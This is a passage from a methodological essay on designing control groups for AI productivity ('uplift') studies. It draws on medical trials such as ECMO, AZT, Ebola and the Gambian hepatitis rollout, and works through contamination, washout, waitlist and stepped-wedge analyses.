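The UK trial produced the more reliable figure, but about 24 more of its control babies would have lived if their death rate had matched that of the babies assigned to ECMO. Weak trials also lead to deaths if they delay a good treatment. Macrae and Field (2016), in *Our study 20 years on*, write that the poor quality of the two early American trials held back the spread of ECMO.

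### AZT and Ebola

The first large trial of the AIDS drug AZT lost its equipoise partway through. *The efficacy of azidothymidine (AZT) in the treatment of patients with AIDS* (1987) reports that 145 patients with advanced disease got AZT and 137 got a placebo, for a planned 24 weeks. Nineteen patients died on the placebo and one on AZT. The organisers stopped the trial early because the drug worked, as Wiki Journal Club's *AZT Trial* notes. By then, only 27 patients had completed the 24 weeks.

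Continuing to give the placebo to such patients would have been indefensible. But stopping meant that the trial couldn't show how long the benefit lasted, and there were already signs that it might fade. Among AZT patients with full AIDS, the count of a key immune cell had fallen back to its starting level after 12 weeks. The result also didn't settle whether people at an earlier stage of infection should get the drug. In *A controlled trial of early versus late treatment with zidovudine* (another name for AZT), some of these patients got the drug at once and others got a placebo until their disease progressed. Over more than two years, 23 of the 170 early starters died, compared with 20 in the group that waited. Whether researchers could ethically withhold AZT therefore depended on how advanced a patient's disease was.

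In the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014–15, people argued over whether trials should have control groups before any treatment had been shown to work in humans. Two infected American aid workers had recovered after receiving ZMapp, a mixture of antibodies that had worked in monkeys, and the press called it a secret serum. Opponents of randomised trials argued that with a death rate as high as 70% and few other options, it was wrong to deny anyone a chance at an experimental drug. Médecins Sans Frontières, which ran many of the treatment centres, doubted that randomising was feasible.

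The National Academies later sided with the supporters of randomised trials. Around 90% of new drugs fail, and an untested drug can kill a patient who would have lived. The Ebola death rate was also far less stable than opponents of randomised trials had assumed. Across the three worst-hit countries, it fell from 61.5% in July 2014 to 40.7% a year later as care improved. If every patient in July 2015 had been given a useless drug and compared with patients from the year before, the drug would have seemed to save about 21 lives in every hundred.

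Only one treatment trial in the Ebola epidemic randomised its patients. *Anti-Ebola therapy for patients with Ebola virus disease* reports that it enrolled 72 people, 0.25% of those who fell ill. Eight of 36 patients died with ZMapp and 13 of 35 with standard care. This gave a 91.2% probability that ZMapp was better, below the researchers' threshold of 97.5%. The trial showed that people would agree to randomisation once someone had explained it clearly. But the National Academies' *New Report Outlines How to Improve the Speed, Effectiveness of Clinical Trials* (2017) states that none of the epidemic's treatment trials showed conclusively whether a drug worked.

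A later trial in the Congo randomised 681 patients among four drugs. *Filovirus Neutralising Antibodies* reports that about half of those on ZMapp died, compared with 33.5% and 35.1% on two other antibody treatments. The trial shows that ZMapp, which people had demanded in 2014, was not the best of the four drugs. It can't show whether ZMapp was better than nothing, because every patient got one of the four.

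### What a refusal can mean

People may refuse to join a control group because the treatment works, because they believe it works, or because they dislike going without it.

After the 1987 trial, experts knew that AZT prolonged life in patients with advanced AIDS, at least for some months. A patient had good reason to refuse a placebo, and a researcher who offered her one would have acted wrongly even if she had accepted. In 2014, people strongly believed in ZMapp but had very little evidence that it worked. A researcher could fairly ask them to take part in a trial as long as she was honest about what nobody knew, and they could fairly refuse. The METR participant who compared working without AI to walking across a city was describing discomfort, which may have nothing to do with results. Researchers can pay participants for discomfort or keep it short.

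A developer asked to work for two hours without AI usually believes that AI helps her, dislikes working without it, or both. Experts know without a trial that AI helps with some tasks, such as making the same small edit in 300 files. For experienced developers' work as a whole, METR's trials left it somewhat unclear whether AI helps or hinders them. Either way, the main thing she could lose is time.

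When a trial bars a student from AI for a term, her loss is harder to judge. AI may help her finish assignments without helping her learn, and if teachers honestly disagree about whether it does, Freedman's condition holds. She may still be harmed, because a term is long, the grade may stay on her record, and classmates with AI may be competing for the same places. If the researcher is also her teacher, she may not feel free to refuse to take part.

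When a trial takes AI support away from a clinician, the clinician may object, but the patient bears the risk. The patient may have no opinion about the software, or not know it exists, so whether withholding it counts as a harm depends only on the evidence that it works. If good trials have shown that it catches dangerous conditions clinicians miss, removing it exposes patients to serious and possibly irreversible harm. Otherwise, a control group without the software is as acceptable as in any other medical trial.

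### Does the medical argument carry over to AI?

Some of what participants lose when a study withholds AI counts as a harm. They may get less work done, and a freelancer who misses a deadline may lose a client. They also lose practice with AI. If using AI well is a skill that takes months to build, a long ban leaves them behind colleagues who kept using it, and paying them for their hours doesn't restore the skill.

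In most uplift studies, participants lose little by working without AI, and the loss is brief and easy to compensate. If a developer spends two hours on a task that would have taken one hour with AI, she loses an hour, but a trial like METR's pays her for both. The loss can be much larger on a 20-hour task, but researchers can limit task length. Some control groups lose nothing they were entitled to, as when a safety study denies amateurs AI help with a mock version of a dangerous laboratory task.

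People who resist the comparison with medicine can add that strong beliefs have been wrong before, as when METR's developers thought AI had sped them up. The medical cases only partly support this. Believers in ECMO and AZT were right that the treatments saved lives, but the ECMO doctors were badly wrong about the size of the benefit because they had misjudged how babies would do without the machine. Possible error about the size of a benefit is a weak reason to keep a control group when lives depend on the treatment and everyone agrees on the direction of the effect, but a much better one in an uplift study, where researchers usually want to know the size of the effect and the control group loses a few hours.

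Researchers have ethical grounds for choosing a different design when public evidence shows that AI prevents serious or lasting harm and the control group would bear that harm. This applies to patients whose clinicians use a proven system. Researchers should compare that system with another good one, or test the effect of adding a new tool to it. The same rule applies to a student who would spend a term without AI, if there is good evidence that AI helps her learn. If there isn't, researchers can reduce the unfairness by using ungraded work, shortening the ban, or giving the control group access later.

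The reasons against withholding AI from developers are only practical. The statistician Paul Meier, whom Freedman quotes, thought that most people would give up "a modest expected gain" to help researchers learn something. Freedman, thinking especially of the very ill, doubted that enough of them would. METR asked developers to risk only a few dull hours of paid work, and many still refused. METR did nothing wrong by asking, but it needs a design that doesn't require developers to agree to give up AI, or a way to make agreeing more attractive.

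## How people behave in a no-AI group

Even if METR had paid enough for every developer to accept random assignment, it would still have had to monitor how they behaved afterward. People who agree to work without AI may use it anyway, benefit from colleagues who use it, or change how hard they work because they know they don't have it. Some of these behaviors make AI look less useful than it is, and others make it look more useful.

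The invented tasks from earlier, which take an average of 5 hours without AI and 3 hours with it, show how much each habit can shift the result.

### What controls may use

For a project at the research institute RAND, Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 practitioners in July and August 2025 about 16 uplift studies. The studies ranged from fewer than 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110, and six were about biology. Only one interviewee worked for an AI company, so the interviews provide little evidence about how these companies run their own studies.

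The control groups in these studies varied widely in what they could use. Some had only basic internet search or tools without AI, while others could turn to human experts or other software. One interviewee pointed out that programmers had autocomplete before they had AI assistants, so any uplift figure for programmers is relative to some earlier tool. The interviewees wanted researchers to state which tool or way of working AI displaces, and to agree on standard control conditions for common settings. Standard conditions would make studies easier to compare, but they can become outdated. For example, "ordinary internet access" meant no chatbots in 2021 but now includes AI summaries at the top of search results.

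### Contamination and spillover

One interviewee expected far more cheating in uplift studies than in drug trials, especially where the control group has internet access. A patient in a drug trial probably can't get the drug, but a participant who is supposed to use only web search can open a chatbot in another tab.

Contamination makes uplift look too small. If a fifth of the control group secretly uses AI on the invented tasks, the group's average time falls from 5 hours to 4.6, and the measured saving falls from 2 hours to 1.6. The estimate is then a fifth below the true effect, assuming those who cheat gain as much from AI as everyone else. They may well gain more, since people are most tempted to cheat where AI helps most.

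In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026), 1,174 adults in Argentina solved a business problem online, with or without a chatbot. The control group had good reason to cheat, because the best answers earned about 15 times the hourly minimum wage for some 20 minutes' work. Paskov and colleagues describe this as a basic trade-off, since rewards for good results make a study more like real work but also tempt the control group to break the rules. Any cheating in Argentina would have shrunk the measured effect, which was still very large. The same amount of cheating would matter more in a study with a barely detectable true effect.

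Practitioners interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggested handing out restricted laptops or blocking AI sites on the network to make cheating harder. They also suggested monitoring the control group and removing anyone who breaks the rules. But the people who cheat may be the ones who were struggling, in which case removing them would make the control group look more capable than it was and again shrink the measured uplift.

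Another remedy is an amnesty, in which participants can admit after the study, without penalty, that they used AI. Some will still keep quiet, so the number who admit it is only a minimum, but even a rough count helps researchers correct the uplift estimate statistically. Several interviewees thought that rewarding people for following the rules was at least as important as catching those who don't.

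Spillover is less deliberate. A control who never opens a chatbot may still copy a template that a colleague made with one, or pick up a shortcut that the colleague learned from it. If this saves controls half an hour per task, the measured saving falls from 2 hours to 1.5. Spillover can also make AI look better than it is. If developers with AI write twice as much code and the controls have to review it, the controls get less of their own work done.

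Researchers can limit spillover by scheduling the two groups at different times or recruiting people who don't know each other. But realistic studies have the most spillover, because people who work side by side for months will talk. Having participants work alone in a laboratory for an hour prevents this, but it doesn't much resemble a job.

### Discouragement, rivalry and expectations

Some controls feel unlucky to have been assigned to work without AI and stop trying. Methodologists call this resentful demoralisation, and it makes uplift look too large. If the AI group takes 3 hours and discouraged controls take 6 hours instead of 5, AI appears to save 3 hours instead of 2.

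Others try to prove that they can do without AI. This is called the John Henry effect, after the railway worker in American legend who raced a steam drill. If competitive controls finish in 4.5 hours, the apparent saving is only 1.5 hours. Both reactions can occur in the same group and partly cancel out, so a normal-looking average doesn't show that everyone worked normally. Rivalry probably fades faster than discouragement, so a long study would tend to overstate uplift more than a short one.

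Randomising tasks instead of people doesn't remove the problem. A developer who works both with and without AI can put less effort into the tasks randomly assigned to be done without it, and the developer in METR's second trial who finished none of those tasks may be an extreme case. Researchers can ask both groups about effort and frustration, which should reveal whether the control group has given up, although people don't always admit to slacking.

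Participants' expectations are harder to deal with. A drug trial can give the control group an identical pill, but participants in an uplift study know whether they are using a chatbot. Those who expect AI to help may persist for longer when they have it and give up sooner when they don't, and both inflate the measured uplift. Expectations can also reduce it if people trust AI so much that they stop checking its work. Paskov and colleagues report that some researchers hide from graders and analysts which group each result came from. This prevents graders' expectations from affecting the scores, but it doesn't remove the effect of participants' expectations.

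Whether the measured effect should include the influence of participants' expectations about AI depends on the question. An employer should want it included, because its staff will have expectations about AI too. Someone should want it excluded if they are trying to learn what the model itself contributes, or to compare two studies whose participants had heard different things about AI.

### A control group that stayed

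*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which people did accept being placed in a no-AI group. Active Site, a research nonprofit, recruited 153 novices, most of them undergraduates, to attempt a set of laboratory tasks over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Of these, 77 chosen at random could use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 could use only the internet.

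To keep the control group from using AI, Active Site had participants work on laptops it supplied, and it blocked chatbots and AI search summaries for the controls on both the device and the network. It also blocked email and messaging, kept the two groups in separate rooms, and logged what people did on their screens. In exit surveys, four of the 76 controls admitted to occasional AI use, and excluding them changed none of the conclusions.

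The controls also kept attending, with 64 people in each group present for at least 35 of the 39 four-hour sessions. The two groups reported similar effort and frustration throughout, so there is little sign of discouragement or rivalry. This is notable because the controls became more convinced between the second week and the eighth that AI would have helped them. Over the same period, the people who had AI became less convinced that it was helping.

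The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), and five without it (6.6%). Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* notes that so few people succeeded that one or two lucky participants could change the result. The AI group got further through most of the intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 times. The trial is therefore good evidence against a very large uplift from mid-2025 models, but weak evidence about whether there was a modest one.

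Active Site's strict rules also barred participants from emailing a friend or posting a question on a forum, as a stuck novice could have done before chatbots. The AI group could ask a chatbot instead, but the control group had no one to ask. This was deliberate, since the trial was meant to represent a novice working without outside help. A study of ordinary students or employees with the same rules would probably overstate uplift, because it would take away the help that people relied on before AI.

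Nobody has directly tested why these novices accepted working without AI when METR's developers refused, but the two situations differ in several ways. The novices had no established habit of using AI for the work. The tasks belonged to the study, whereas METR's developers brought their own projects, so every hour they lost delayed something they cared about. Active Site paid by the hour with a bonus for completing the protocol, which is probably a stronger incentive for an undergraduate in summer than $50 an hour is for an experienced programmer. The controls also gained laboratory experience even without AI. Finally, the novices were assigned to a group once, while METR's developers faced a new random assignment with every task.

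Participants accepted their assignment partly because Active Site excluded anyone who refused to be randomised. The approach may also not carry over to skilled workers. One of the trial's authors, writing for METR (2026), expects teams of experts to be harder to recruit than novices. He puts the trial's cost at $1.9 million and thinks finding good staff is a greater obstacle than money.

### Losing AI and never having had it

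The novices had another advantage as a control group. Active Site admitted only people with at most two weeks' hands-on experience of such work, so the controls weren't used to doing it with AI. Their results were probably close to what a newcomer would have achieved before chatbots existed. A developer who has used AI every day for a year can't provide that comparison, because taking AI away from her for a day shows how she copes with losing it.

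Research on caffeine has the same problem. A regular coffee drinker who skips her morning cup may do worse on a test partly because she is in withdrawal. Comparing that score with her score after a cup overstates how much coffee would help someone who never drinks it.

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, deliberately took AI away from some participants in three experiments with 1,222 people. Participants first solved a series of problems either on their own or with a chatbot that had the answers. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning and gave everyone the same three final problems to solve unaided. Participants could skip any problem, and wrong answers carried no penalty.

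| Experiment | People analysed | Solved, after losing AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after losing AI | Skipped, never had AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, repeated | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first row overstates the difference because the exclusions left the control group stronger on average. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weak participants in the AI group could pass by copying the chatbot's answers. Exclusions removed 26% of the control group and only 3% of the AI group. In the repeat, they screened participants before anyone had AI, and exclusions were about equal. They also gave the control group a sidebar of worked solutions that it had already seen, and removed it at the same time as the chatbot so that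 both groups lost something from the screen. The difference in problems solved shrank to six percentage points, and the difference in skipping could have been due to chance.

In the repeat, 61% of those with AI said they had mainly used it to get answers. This group solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the controls. People chose how to use the chatbot, so other differences between them may explain the gap, although their scores beforehand were similar.

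The results from Argentina suggest the opposite. After the business problem, Cruces and colleagues took the chatbot away and asked everyone about the problem's root cause and other details. Those who had used AI did no worse than the controls, and the less educated did slightly better. But participants had just worked through the case and were paid for good answers, whereas Liu and colleagues set new problems and paid people the same regardless of score. Losing AI may do little harm when people already know the material and are paid to do well.

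Neither study gives much evidence about programmers with ten years' experience. Both tested people minutes after a single short session, and Liu and colleagues don't know whether the drop lasts for hours or days. Their controls had also just practised on a dozen problems that the AI group could give to a chatbot. An experienced programmer practised years ago, so she may have lost less skill, but she has also had far longer than the participants to build her work around AI.

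For *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026), Oh, Lee and colleagues asked heavy chatbot users in South Korea to go without chatbots for four working days and keep a diary. They analysed the ten who kept to the rules. The participants often underestimated how long tasks would take. Some put work off until they could use AI again, and one stopped polishing her English emails to her professor. The researchers interpret this as a result of people having arranged their workflows around AI, not as a loss of skill.

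Ten people are too few to show how common such reactions are, but their diaries show how a short ban can distort a measurement. If participants postpone hard tasks and catch up the following week, their output without AI looks too low. Controls who know they will get AI later have the same incentive to wait. If participants lower their standards, they finish sooner, and a study that measures only hours will understate uplift. One student said she would not have joined if she had had a coding assignment that week. METR encountered the same selection effect.

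### Three kinds of "without AI"

"Without AI" can mean that a person never had it, lost it today, or lost it and has since readjusted. The invented tasks show how much the choice of meaning can matter. Suppose they take 3 hours with AI and the following times without it.

| The person without AI | Hours without AI | Apparent saving from AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Never had it | 5 | 2 hours (40%) |
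| Lost it today | 7 | 4 hours (57%) |
| Lost it and readjusted | 5.5 | 2.5 hours (45%) |

The saving measured on the day she loses AI splits into two parts:

Hours when lost today − hours with AI = ( hours after readjusting − hours with AI ) + ( hours when lost today − hours after readjusting )

Here the 4 hours are the sum of the 2.5 hours that AI saves her in the long run and the 1.5 hours that the disruption adds temporarily. She may never get back to 5 hours if her unaided skills have faded or her colleagues have stopped sharing what they know. She could also end up taking less than 5 hours if AI taught her something.

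The same problem arises in medical crossover trials, where each patient takes both treatments, one after the other in random order, and serves as her own comparison. There is usually a washout period between treatments to let the first drug leave her body. Researchers can often calculate how long it must last. If half of a drug disappears every six hours, only about 3% is left after 30 hours. Washout doesn't help when a treatment changes the patient permanently, so crossover trials are unsuitable for testing cures.

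METR's developer trials resemble a crossover trial with dozens of periods and no washout, since a developer might lose AI for one task and get it back for the next. This probably mattered little in early 2025, because most of the developers had never used Cursor and had years of recent practice without it. By late 2025, random assignment was taking away tools that many developers used every day. Some of the apparent change between the two trials may therefore be because developers had become worse at working without AI at short notice, not because AI had improved. Nobody has measured how much. This bias inflates measured uplift, whereas the missing developers and tasks probably reduce it, which is another reason not to treat METR's estimate as a strict lower bound.

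The closest evidence on how long a washout for AI would have to be comes from Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*. They offered 625 regular ChatGPT users in the United States $40 a week to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or a single day, and blocked more than thirty assistants. The two-week group spent more time with other people than the one-day group did, and the gap was still growing at the end, so two weeks was not long enough for people's social habits to settle. Some people in that group asked friends or colleagues questions they would otherwise have put to AI.

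Working time, by contrast, did not differ between the groups and showed no trend. Zhao and colleagues did not measure output, so people may have readjusted within days, or they may have worked the same hours and got less done. Two weeks after the ban ended, the group that had stopped for longer still reported using AI less, although their usage records did not clearly confirm it. A crossover trial that puts the no-AI period first might therefore also need to allow time for behavior to settle in its "with AI" period.

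### Which comparison each decision needs

A safety team that wants to know whether a model could turn an amateur into a threat needs people who have never had AI for the task. Active Site's control group came close. Such a group will get harder to find, because students who have asked chatbots for help throughout their education bring that habit to tasks they have never tried. Active Site also gave all participants four hours of AI training before randomly assigning them to groups. This evened out their skill with the tools, but it meant the controls used AI shortly before losing access to it.

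A company deciding whether to buy AI for staff who don't use it also needs the comparison with people who never had it. A company deciding whether to renew licences for staff who already use AI should consider how they would work without it once they had readjusted, and count the disruption as a one-off cost. A hospital planning for an outage needs to know what happens on the day AI becomes unavailable, and a long washout would hide those immediate effects.

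Forecasters who ask how much AI speeds up AI research want to compare today's laboratories with laboratories that never had AI. No current employee can provide that comparison. People who have readjusted to working without AI are the closest substitute, though they would still be working in teams hired and organised with AI in mind.

To test whether AI erodes skills, the useful comparison is between people who lost AI and have readjusted to working without it and similar people who never had it. Neither group uses AI during the comparison, and any remaining difference is the lasting effect of having used it.

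METR's design measures the effect of losing AI today, but most people who cite its figures want to know about one of the other two. A proper washout would be expensive. Four weeks of full-time work without AI before measurement began would cost $8,000 per developer at $50 an hour, or $24,000 at the rate METR paid in its first trial. A longer ban would also give people more time to cheat, and developers who turned down a few hours without AI are unlikely to accept a month.

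## Delaying access: waitlists and stepped-wedge trials

People who refuse to give up a tool they already use may still agree to wait for one they have never had. In a waitlist design, everyone eventually gets the treatment, and those randomly assigned to wait serve as the control group until they do. In a stepped-wedge design, groups move from control to treatment on successive dates, in random order, until all are treated. Either design lets researchers promise access to everyone who joins, which should make refusals rarer. But the control group lasts only until everyone has access, and people who are waiting for a tool may behave differently from people who never expected it.

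### What waiting does to people

Suppose 200 developers want a new coding agent, and their employer decides who gets it. A researcher records everyone's work for a month. She then gives the agent to 100 developers chosen at random and tells the other 100 that they will get it in four weeks. After four weeks she compares the two groups, and the waiting group gets the agent. Four weeks later she can compare developers who have eight weeks of experience with those who have four, but she no longer has a group working without the agent.

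Let Y(wait) be a developer's output while she waits, and Y(0) what it would have been if nobody had promised her anything. The trial measures:

Y(1) − Y(wait) = [ Y(1) − Y(0) ] + [ Y(0) − Y(wait) ]

The uplift is Y(1) − Y(0). The other bracket is the effect of being told to wait, and the trial can't separate the two.

Psychotherapy researchers have studied this problem the most, because many of their trials use waitlists. *Waiting list may be a nocebo condition in psychotherapy trials* (2014) combined 49 trials of cognitive behavioural therapy for depression, with 2,730 participants. (A nocebo is an inactive treatment that makes people worse because they expect it to.) The odds of improvement were 2.9 times as high with no treatment as on a waitlist (confidence interval 1.3 to 5.7). If 20% of patients on a waitlist improved, about 42% of untreated patients would. However, the difference didn't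 hold up after attempts to adjust for publication bias, the tendency for striking results to be published more often.

*The overestimation of the effect sizes of psychotherapies for depression* (Cuijpers, Miguel and colleagues, 2024) compared 333 trials by type of control group. On average, therapy beat a waitlist by 0.95 standard deviations but usual care by only 0.63. Patients in therapy seemed to improve about equally in both kinds of trial, while those on waitlists improved by 0.37 standard deviations and those in usual care by 0.64. Therapy therefore looked better against waitlists mainly because the patients on them did worse. Some of the gap between waitlists and usual care is probably due to the help that usual care provides, so it doesn't show how much harm waiting does.

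Cunningham, Kypri and McCambridge (2013), in *Exploratory randomized controlled trial evaluating the impact of a waiting list control design*, isolated the effect of waiting by giving everyone the same treatment. They sent 185 problem drinkers in Toronto personalised feedback on their drinking. They told half that the feedback was the intervention, and the other half that it was some information while they waited four weeks for the intervention.

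After four weeks, 157 people reported back. The groups did not differ on any of the three planned measures of drinking. On a fourth, which Cunningham and colleagues added later, 27.6% of those told they had the intervention were drinking within safe limits, compared with 13.6% of those told to wait. Among people who had already started to change their drinking, those told to wait had about six more drinks a week than the others. These two results fit the idea that people told to wait put off changing, but they are weak evidence because one comes from a measure added afterwards and the other from a subgroup.

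A much larger repeat, *Effects of a waiting list control design on alcohol consumption* (2024), randomised 3,388 people. Those told they had the intervention reported drinking 5% less than those told to wait, with a range from 17% less to 8% more. Only 954 people answered the follow-up, so the trial neither confirms the effect nor rules it out. Its protocol, which has the same title, mentions a smoking trial in which some people in the control group disliked having to wait and decided to quit later.

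Waitlists very likely exaggerate the benefits of therapy for depression, but it is unclear how much of this comes from the waiting. In an AI trial, waiting could bias the result in either direction, depending on what researchers measure. Suppose the developer with the four invented tasks from earlier is on a waitlist and puts off task 4, which takes eight hours by hand, until she has the agent. The three tasks she finishes by hand average 4 hours each, and all four would average 3 hours each with AI, so AI seems to save one hour per task when it actually saves two. If researchers count finished tasks instead, they will credit AI with an extra task that she would have done by hand if she had not been waiting for the agent.

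Researchers could avoid this by not telling people that they are waiting. The trial protocol *Effects of a drinking motives and readiness to change tailored digital alcohol intervention* takes this approach and offers the control group help after the trial. But in an AI trial, the promise of access persuades people to join. As a compromise, researchers could promise access by a certain date without saying exactly when it will come. Fixing the task list and deadlines in advance also leaves less room to postpone work.

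A waitlist sometimes matches what people would experience outside a trial. *Methods for pragmatic randomized clinical trials of pain therapies* notes that British patients often wait a long time for treatment of persistent pain, so a waitlist there resembles ordinary care. A waitlist for AI access would be similarly realistic at a company whose staff usually wait months for a software licence.

### The Gambian vaccine rollout

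The stepped-wedge design got its name from a vaccine trial in The Gambia. A hepatitis B vaccine became available in the early 1980s, but nobody knew whether giving it to infants would prevent liver cancer decades later, and the country lacked the resources to introduce it everywhere at once. *The Gambia Hepatitis Intervention Study (GHIS)* (2014), a report by the International Agency for Research on Cancer, describes how vaccination teams added it to their routine injections one team at a time between July 1986 and February 1990. The teams started in random order, in 17 steps 10 to 12 weeks apart (Brown and Lilford, *The stepped wedge trial design*, 2006).

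The study enrolled 124,577 children, of whom 61,065 got the hepatitis vaccine. To help identify the children later, the teams gave the tuberculosis vaccine, which leaves a scar, in the left forearm of those who had received the hepatitis vaccine and in the right forearm of the others. The hepatitis vaccine was about 95% effective against chronic infection. Liver cancer develops so slowly that IARC was still waiting for a clear answer in 2014, when the participants were in their twenties.

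The Gambian trial still had a control group after the rollout ended because researchers could keep following the children born too early to get the vaccine. A software team stops being a control when it gets the new tool, so no controls remain once every team has it.

### Four teams and five periods

Suppose a company gives a coding agent to four teams, one team every four weeks, in random order. In this schedule, 1 means a team has the agent and 0 means it is still waiting.

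| Team | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 | Period 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The standard analysis uses an equation that the statisticians Hussey and Hughes popularised:

Y = g + p + θ·X + ε

Y is a team's output in a given period, such as finished tasks per developer per week. The group effect g varies by team, since some teams are always faster than others. The period effect p varies by period but is the same for all teams. X is the 1 or 0 from the schedule, θ is the effect of having the agent, and ε is the remaining error.

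Without the period effect, the analysis can show an effect of the agent where none exists. Suppose the agent is useless, but every team finishes 10 tasks a week in period 1 and one more in each later period because the code is getting easier to work with. The ten team-periods with the agent average 13 tasks a week, and the ten without it average 11. The agent seems to add two tasks a week because most of the team-periods with it come late in the schedule, when everyone is faster.

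Including p in the equation removes this error. In period 3, teams A and B have the agent, C and D don't, and all four finish 12 tasks a week, so the estimated effect is zero. Periods 1 and 5 don't allow this comparison, because nobody has the agent in period 1 and everybody has it in period 5. Period 1 is still useful because it shows how the teams differed before they got the agent. As *How should a cluster randomized trial be analyzed?* explains, a trial with four starting dates needs a separate term for each of the five periods.

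*Analysis of cluster randomised stepped wedge trials with repeated cross-sectional samples* (Hemming, Taljaard and Forbes, 2017) criticises a significant number of published trials for major flaws, such as failing to adjust for trends over time. An earlier review, *Analysis and reporting of stepped wedge randomised controlled trials*, found that one of ten completed trials had made no such adjustment. The omission would be especially harmful in an AI trial, because the other tools that participants use are likely to improve within months.

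### When the effect depends on experience

The equation has only one θ, so it assumes that the agent has its full effect immediately and that this effect never changes. But developers may take weeks to learn how to use an agent well. *Analysis of stepped wedge cluster randomized trials* (Kenny, Voldal and colleagues, 2021) shows that when the effect changes with exposure, the time since a group started treatment, the standard equation's estimate is on average a weighted sum of the effects at each length of exposure, and some of the weights can be negative.

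The weights depend on a quantity φ, which is the share of the variation in team averages that comes from lasting differences between teams instead of random noise. Kenny and colleagues' formula gives these weights for the four-team schedule:

| Time since the team got the agent | φ = 0 | φ = 0.5 | φ = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First period | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Second period | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
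| Third period | 0.1 | −0.05 | −0.1 |
| Fourth period | 0 | −0.15 | −0.2 |

Suppose the agent adds nothing in a team's first period, then 1, 3 and 4 tasks a week in the next three. A simple average, which weights each period at 0.25, gives a gain of 2 tasks a week. With φ at 0.5, the standard equation gives 0.3 × 1 − 0.05 × 3 − 0.15 × 4 = −0.45, so the agent appears to reduce output by almost half a task a week even though it never slows anyone down.

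In the schedule, for example, team D gets the agent in period 5, when the only teams left to compare it with, A, B and C, already have it. Those teams are still learning, so their output rises by 1, 2 and 1 tasks a week between periods 4 and 5, while D gains nothing in its first period with the agent. Under the equation, A, B and C already had the full effect in period 4, so their progress counts as part of the period effect, and D seems to have fallen behind because of the agent.

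If the effect fades instead, the equation overestimates its average. An agent that adds 4, 3, 1 and 0 tasks a week in successive periods also has an average effect of 2, but the equation gives 4.45, which is more than the agent adds in any period. The effect could fade if developers try hard at first and then lose interest, or if code written quickly with the agent causes extra work later.

Collecting more data from each team can make the bias worse. In an example from Kenny and colleagues, φ is 0.34 with ten observations per group in each period and 0.72 with fifty. Each team's average becomes less noisy, so lasting differences between teams make up more of the remaining variation.

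Researchers can address this by replacing the single θ with a separate effect for each period since adoption, θ₁ to θ₄. They can then report the average of the four, or the last one if they care about the long term, but they should choose in advance. The estimates are less precise, and the method assumes that all teams learn at the same pace. The estimate of θ₄ is especially fragile because it depends on team A in period 5, when there is no team without the agent to compare it with. A sixth period would help if the effect has levelled off by then, since team B would also be in its fourth period with the agent.

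Researchers can also reduce the problem by making the periods longer or leaving out data from the weeks just after a team starts. Becker and colleagues saw no clear improvement over developers' first 50 hours with Cursor. Learning may therefore matter less than people expect, but a trial should be able to detect it.

### When the AI model changes midway

An AI company may also update the model during the trial. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that a model had begun refusing more requests although its name had not changed, and that the earlier version was no longer available. If an update like this comes at the start of period 4, team A will have used the old version for two periods and team B for one, while teams C and D will use only the new one.

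The effect now depends on calendar time, which the standard equation handles better than learning. Lee, Turner and Kenny (2025), in *Analysis of Stepped‐Wedge Cluster Randomized Trials When Treatment Effects Vary*, show that the equation then never gives a period's effect a negative weight. In the four-team schedule, the weights are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 for periods 2, 3 and 4. If the old version adds one task a week and the new one, arriving in period 4, adds three, the equation gives 1.6, close to the true average of 1.67 over those periods. But this average combines the two versions, and anyone deciding whether to buy the new one needs its effect alone.

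Estimating effects by time since adoption can make matters worse here. Lee and colleagues show that the estimate can even have the wrong sign if the effect depends on calendar time, and that estimating effects by calendar period can fail just as badly if the effect depends on experience. In an AI trial, the effect is likely to depend on both, because developers learn while the model changes. Lee and colleagues do not analyze this combined case.

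Another option is to treat the two versions as separate interventions, using methods like those in *Time-varying treatment effect models in stepped-wedge cluster-randomized trials with multiple interventions* (2025). This avoids mixing the versions, but the four-team schedule provides little data for it. The estimate of the new version's effect would depend mostly on period 4, when team D is the only team without that version.

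Keeping the version fixed, as *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends, is simpler, but it requires the AI company's cooperation, and the result may apply to an outdated model by the time the trial ends. Fixing the version also doesn't stop rival tools from improving. If a rival releases a better agent in period 4, the waiting teams may gain more from it than teams that already have the trial's agent, which would shrink the measured uplift even though the trial's agent hasn't changed.

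### Is a stepped wedge fairer, or only slower?

Brown and Lilford argue for the stepped-wedge design on ethical grounds. If people already believe that a treatment does more good than harm, it may be wrong to withhold it from a control group for the whole trial, or to give it to people and then take it away. In a stepped-wedge trial, everyone eventually gets the treatment, and drawing lots is a visibly impartial way to decide the order.

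*Five questions to consider before conducting a stepped wedge trial* disputes this argument for cases where the treatment is given mainly to measure its effect. Without equipoise, researchers have no ethical justification for making anyone wait. If there is equipoise, an ordinary trial is also acceptable and usually quicker.

The four-team schedule supports this objection. It has ten team-periods without the agent, and the last team waits four periods. In a simple waitlist trial, two teams could start in period 2 and the other two in period 3. That trial would have only six team-periods without the agent, and no team would wait more than two periods. Researchers who are sure that the agent helps would therefore withhold it for longer if they chose the stepped wedge.

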